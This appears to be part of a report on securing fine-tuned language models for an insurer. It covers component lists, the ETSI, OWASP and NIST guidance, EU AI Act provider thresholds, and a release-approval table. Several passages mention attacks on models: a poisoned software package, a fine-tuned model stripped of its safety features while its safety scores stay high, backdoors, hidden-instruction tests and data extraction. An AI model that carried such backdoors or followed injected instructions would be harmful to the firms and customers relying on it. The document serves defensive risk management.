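A component list, often called a software bill of materials, records every part of a system and its version. When news of the poisoned LiteLLM releases broke, a firm with such a list could search it for two version numbers instead of inspecting every machine. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, lists ten risks for language-model applications. One entry, *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain* (2025), also recommends signing the component list and using it to track licences.

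The insurer's list should include the exact base model, the compressed version, the adapter, the version of the training set, the chat template and every software package. The list will have a large gap unless the base model's developer publishes the text it used for training. OWASP calls component lists for AI an emerging area. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* describes a related option, signed credentials for models and training sets.

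### Building, approving and withdrawing a model

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, sets the most detailed requirements. Firms that follow it must tune models in a separate environment and give people only the access they need. Non-public training data may be present only in training and development environments, so the insurer could not leave a copy of its training set on the inference server. OWASP lists an attack that recovers sensitive data from leaked GPU memory, so firms that rent GPUs have reason to ask the cloud company whether other customers share them.

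ETSI requires a firm that plans to use a published model to repeat evaluations on it before release, rather than rely on the developer's scores. It also recommends testing a major update as a new model, but does not define "major". Each of the insurer's quarterly adapters should count as major, because training on even harmless letters can weaken a model's refusals.

Once the model is running, the firm must log what the system and its users do. The insurer should record the prompt, the retrieved passages, the answer and the adapter's fingerprint. These logs will soon hold as much confidential text as the training folder, so they need equally strict permissions and a deletion date. ETSI also recommends logging changes to the standing instructions, which can alter a model's behaviour without changing its weights.

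A signature remains valid after a firm withdraws a model, so the inference server should load only adapters on a current list of approved versions. Engineers can then withdraw an adapter by removing it from the list. They would then restore the last good adapter, or run the base model alone, and replace any passwords an attacker could have reached. ETSI requires firms to test their recovery plans. When a firm retires a model, it must involve whoever controls the data and securely delete the relevant data and settings. The insurer may need to keep one sealed copy until it finishes investigating what went wrong.

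### How widely firms use these controls

There appear to be no 2026 figures for how many firms sign their models, keep component lists for them or rehearse withdrawing them. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that two large model hubs, NVIDIA's NGC and Google's Kaggle, had integrated the OpenSSF signing format by July 2025. This shows that signing is available there, but not how many users check the signatures.

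Even basic precautions are far from universal, since most packages that depended on LiteLLM had not pinned a safe version when attackers poisoned it.

### What the guidance asks of a firm that modifies a model

OWASP warns organisations choosing a base model that there is no strong assurance of where published models came from, and that the documents describing them do not guarantee it either. In one of its examples, which is close to the insurer's situation, an attacker fine-tunes a popular open-weight model to perform well on insurance work and removes important safety features, but keeps its scores on safety benchmarks high. Firms then download the model because they trust the scores.

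In the 2025 edition of its list, OWASP recommends using verifiable sources, checking signatures and fingerprints, and testing the model by attacking it in the firm's intended uses. This guidance covers suppliers thoroughly but does not explain how a firm should approve or retire its own version of the model.

In 2024 NIST, the US standards agency, published SP 800-218A, which adapts its general framework for secure software development to generative AI. *Securing Large Language Model Development and Deployment*, a presentation on NIST's website, applies the framework's four groups of practices to language models: preparing the organisation, protecting the software, producing well-secured software and responding to vulnerabilities. Protecting the software includes preventing unauthorised changes to a model's weights. Fine-tuning creates new weights, so this applies to the insurer as well as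 to the base model's developer. But each firm chooses its own controls under the framework.

NIST is developing more specific guidance in the form of control overlays for AI systems. An overlay selects and adapts controls from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, for one kind of system. Pillitteri and Vassilev (2025), in *New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Project*, acknowledged that guidelines are often "very high-level" and listed data provenance and the secure retraining and decommissioning of models among the subjects that needed attention.

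NIST planned to publish a first draft of its AI security overlays early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. In January it issued *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), an outline covering predictive AI, such as a model that scores claims for fraud. The project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, also lists a planned overlay on adapting large language models, the one the insurer needs, but had no draft of it as of 20 October 2026. NIST renamed the project that day because an executive order had told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". Firms will be free to choose how much of the overlays to use.

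The ETSI standard is the most useful of these for the insurer. It builds on the UK government's code of practice and on earlier British and American guidelines, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. Under the standard, any firm that adapts a model is a developer and any firm that deploys one is a system operator, so the insurer is both. Whoever controls permissions on the claims letters is a data custodian, and must ensure that the model's use suits the sensitivity of its training data.

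A firm that adapts a poorly documented model must justify the choice in a written document, assess the risk, add controls to compensate, and share the document with users. Many firms that start from an open-weight model would probably need to write such a document. The insurer would also have to tell its handlers before each quarterly update. The standard's main weakness is that it requires tests without specifying how many to run or what failure rate is too high.

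National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the ETSI standard. Following it does not establish that a firm complies with the EU's AI Act. Only "harmonised" standards create a legal presumption of compliance, and just one, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, since updated). The Estonian edition of the ETSI standard, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no directive or regulation connected with it.

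### When EU law treats a fine-tuner as the provider

The AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. As a rule of thumb, a model that generates text counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations. A firm that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the new version only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models).

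The European Commission (2025) set an approximate test for this in its guidelines. The firm becomes the provider if its modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. For many language models, the guidelines estimate the number of operations as

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*,

where *P* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of text fragments used in training, counting repeats. Suppose that the developer trained the insurer's base model on 36 trillion fragments, as in two of the Commission's own examples. Suppose also that each of the insurer's 200,000 training examples is 1,000 fragments long and that the team makes three passes through them.

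| | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Training the base model | 6 × 30 billion × 36 trillion | 6.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Threshold | One-third of that | 2.2 × 10²⁴ |
| The insurer's fine-tuning | 6 × 30 billion × 600 million | 1.1 × 10²⁰ |

The insurer uses about one 20,000th of the threshold, and the formula overstates its total because training an adapter skips some of the calculations. *P* is the same for both models, so the insurer would have to train on 12 trillion fragments, a third as much text as the developer used, to cross the threshold.

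If a firm cannot find out or estimate how much computing the original model took, the threshold falls to a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ if the original is classed as posing systemic risk. The insurer would still use about 300 times less computing than the lower figure. But a firm that continued pretraining the same model on 190 billion fragments would exceed that figure while staying far below the normal threshold. Such a firm should get the developer's figure, or make a documented estimate, before it starts.

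A firm can also become a model's provider without training it. This happens if the developer supplies the model outside the EU and clearly excludes its use in the EU, but the firm builds it into a system for the EU market. The insurer should therefore check the licence for such an exclusion before downloading a model. The rules can also apply to a model used only inside the firm. The European Commission counts internal use as placing a model on the market if that use is essential to a service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU. Using a model to draft claims decisions could well meet both conditions.

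A firm that becomes a provider by modifying a model has to document only its own changes and new training data. It also needs a copyright policy and must publish a summary of that data, so the insurer would have to describe its claims letters. If the original model is classed as posing systemic risk, the firm must also notify the Commission and meet further duties on testing, incident reporting and security.

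The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them and expects firms that fine-tune models to become providers only in exceptional cases, according to its *General FAQ*. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the Commission's AI Office plans to start with technical discussions and use its formal powers if those fail.

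### The dates now in force

An amendment in 2026 postponed several parts of the Act. These are the dates that matter most to firms with their own models, as given by European Parliament Research and Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission powers to fine those providers, and the duty to tell people when they are dealing with AI |
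| 2 December 2026 | Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content by certain systems already on the market before August |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for providers of general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |

Some of these duties apply to AI systems, whoever counts as the provider of the model inside them. Customers using the insurer's chat window, for example, must be told that they are talking to AI unless this is obvious.

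The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance. An insurer's model that drafts motor and home claims letters is probably outside that category. But Mayer Brown explains that, under the Commission's draft guidance, a system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and doesn't exclude high-risk uses. The insurer should therefore state in writing what its model is for and rule out uses such as screening job applicants.

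### The insurer's release decision

The head of security, the head of IT and the owner of the data should all sign each release. The head of claims owns the letters, and the chief lawyer owns any legal opinions. This division gives each decision to the person best placed to judge the evidence and deal with the consequences, though no standard described here requires it.

In the table, "tested" means that experiments, real incidents or a direct trial support the check, not that the check catches everything.

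| Risk | Check | Evidence required | Who signs | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone altered the base model after its release | Verify the developer's signature or fingerprint, and compare chat templates | Matching fingerprints and an explanation of every difference in the template | Security staff | Tested |
| The base model has a backdoor | Scan the exact version that will run | Scan results, and a trial of any suspected trigger | Security staff | Tested, mostly on smaller models; trust in the developer is judgement |
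| Someone poisoned the letters | Trace their sources and look for phrases linked to high payments | Records of every edit, and a reviewed list of odd patterns | Data's owner | Mostly judgement |
| The model reveals personal details | Try to extract invented policy numbers planted before training | Extraction rates for numbers that appeared once and many times | Data's owner | Tested; the acceptable rate is judgement |
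| The wrong people can use the adapter | Compare its users with those allowed to read the training documents | A list of permitted users, and failed attempts from other accounts | Data's owner | Tested for access; any exception is judgement |
| Retraining weakened the model's defences | Put the same harmful requests and hidden instructions to the base model and to the old and new adapters | Results from at least 300 questions of each kind, with doubtful answers read by a person | Security staff | Tested; the pass mark is judgement |
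| A hidden instruction causes a harmful action | Try to make the model send a letter or request a payment | Logs showing that ordinary software blocked each attempt | Security staff | Tested for the actions tried |
| A package is malicious or the server is exposed | Install from a lock file, and scan the server from outside the network | Matching package fingerprints and no unexpected open ports | IT staff | Tested |
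| A bad model stays in use | Rehearse a return to the previous adapter | The time it took, and proof that the server rejects the withdrawn version | IT staff | Judgement |

The person who accepts a risk should not be the only one who tests for it. An engineer can measure how many planted policy numbers the model reveals, but the head of claims should decide whether the result is acceptable for real customers. ETSI recommends using independent security testers who know the type of system.

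The evidence on poisoned letters is the weakest, because good records help the team trace a bad letter but may not show that it is bad. The head of claims should sign a statement of what the team could not check, and keep the adapter away from payments. If any of the three refuses to sign, the release should stop unless a named executive accepts the risk in writing.

Each approval should include the fingerprints of the files the team tested, and the inference server should load an adapter only if all three approvals match. This would prevent engineers from putting April's adapter into service based on January's tests.
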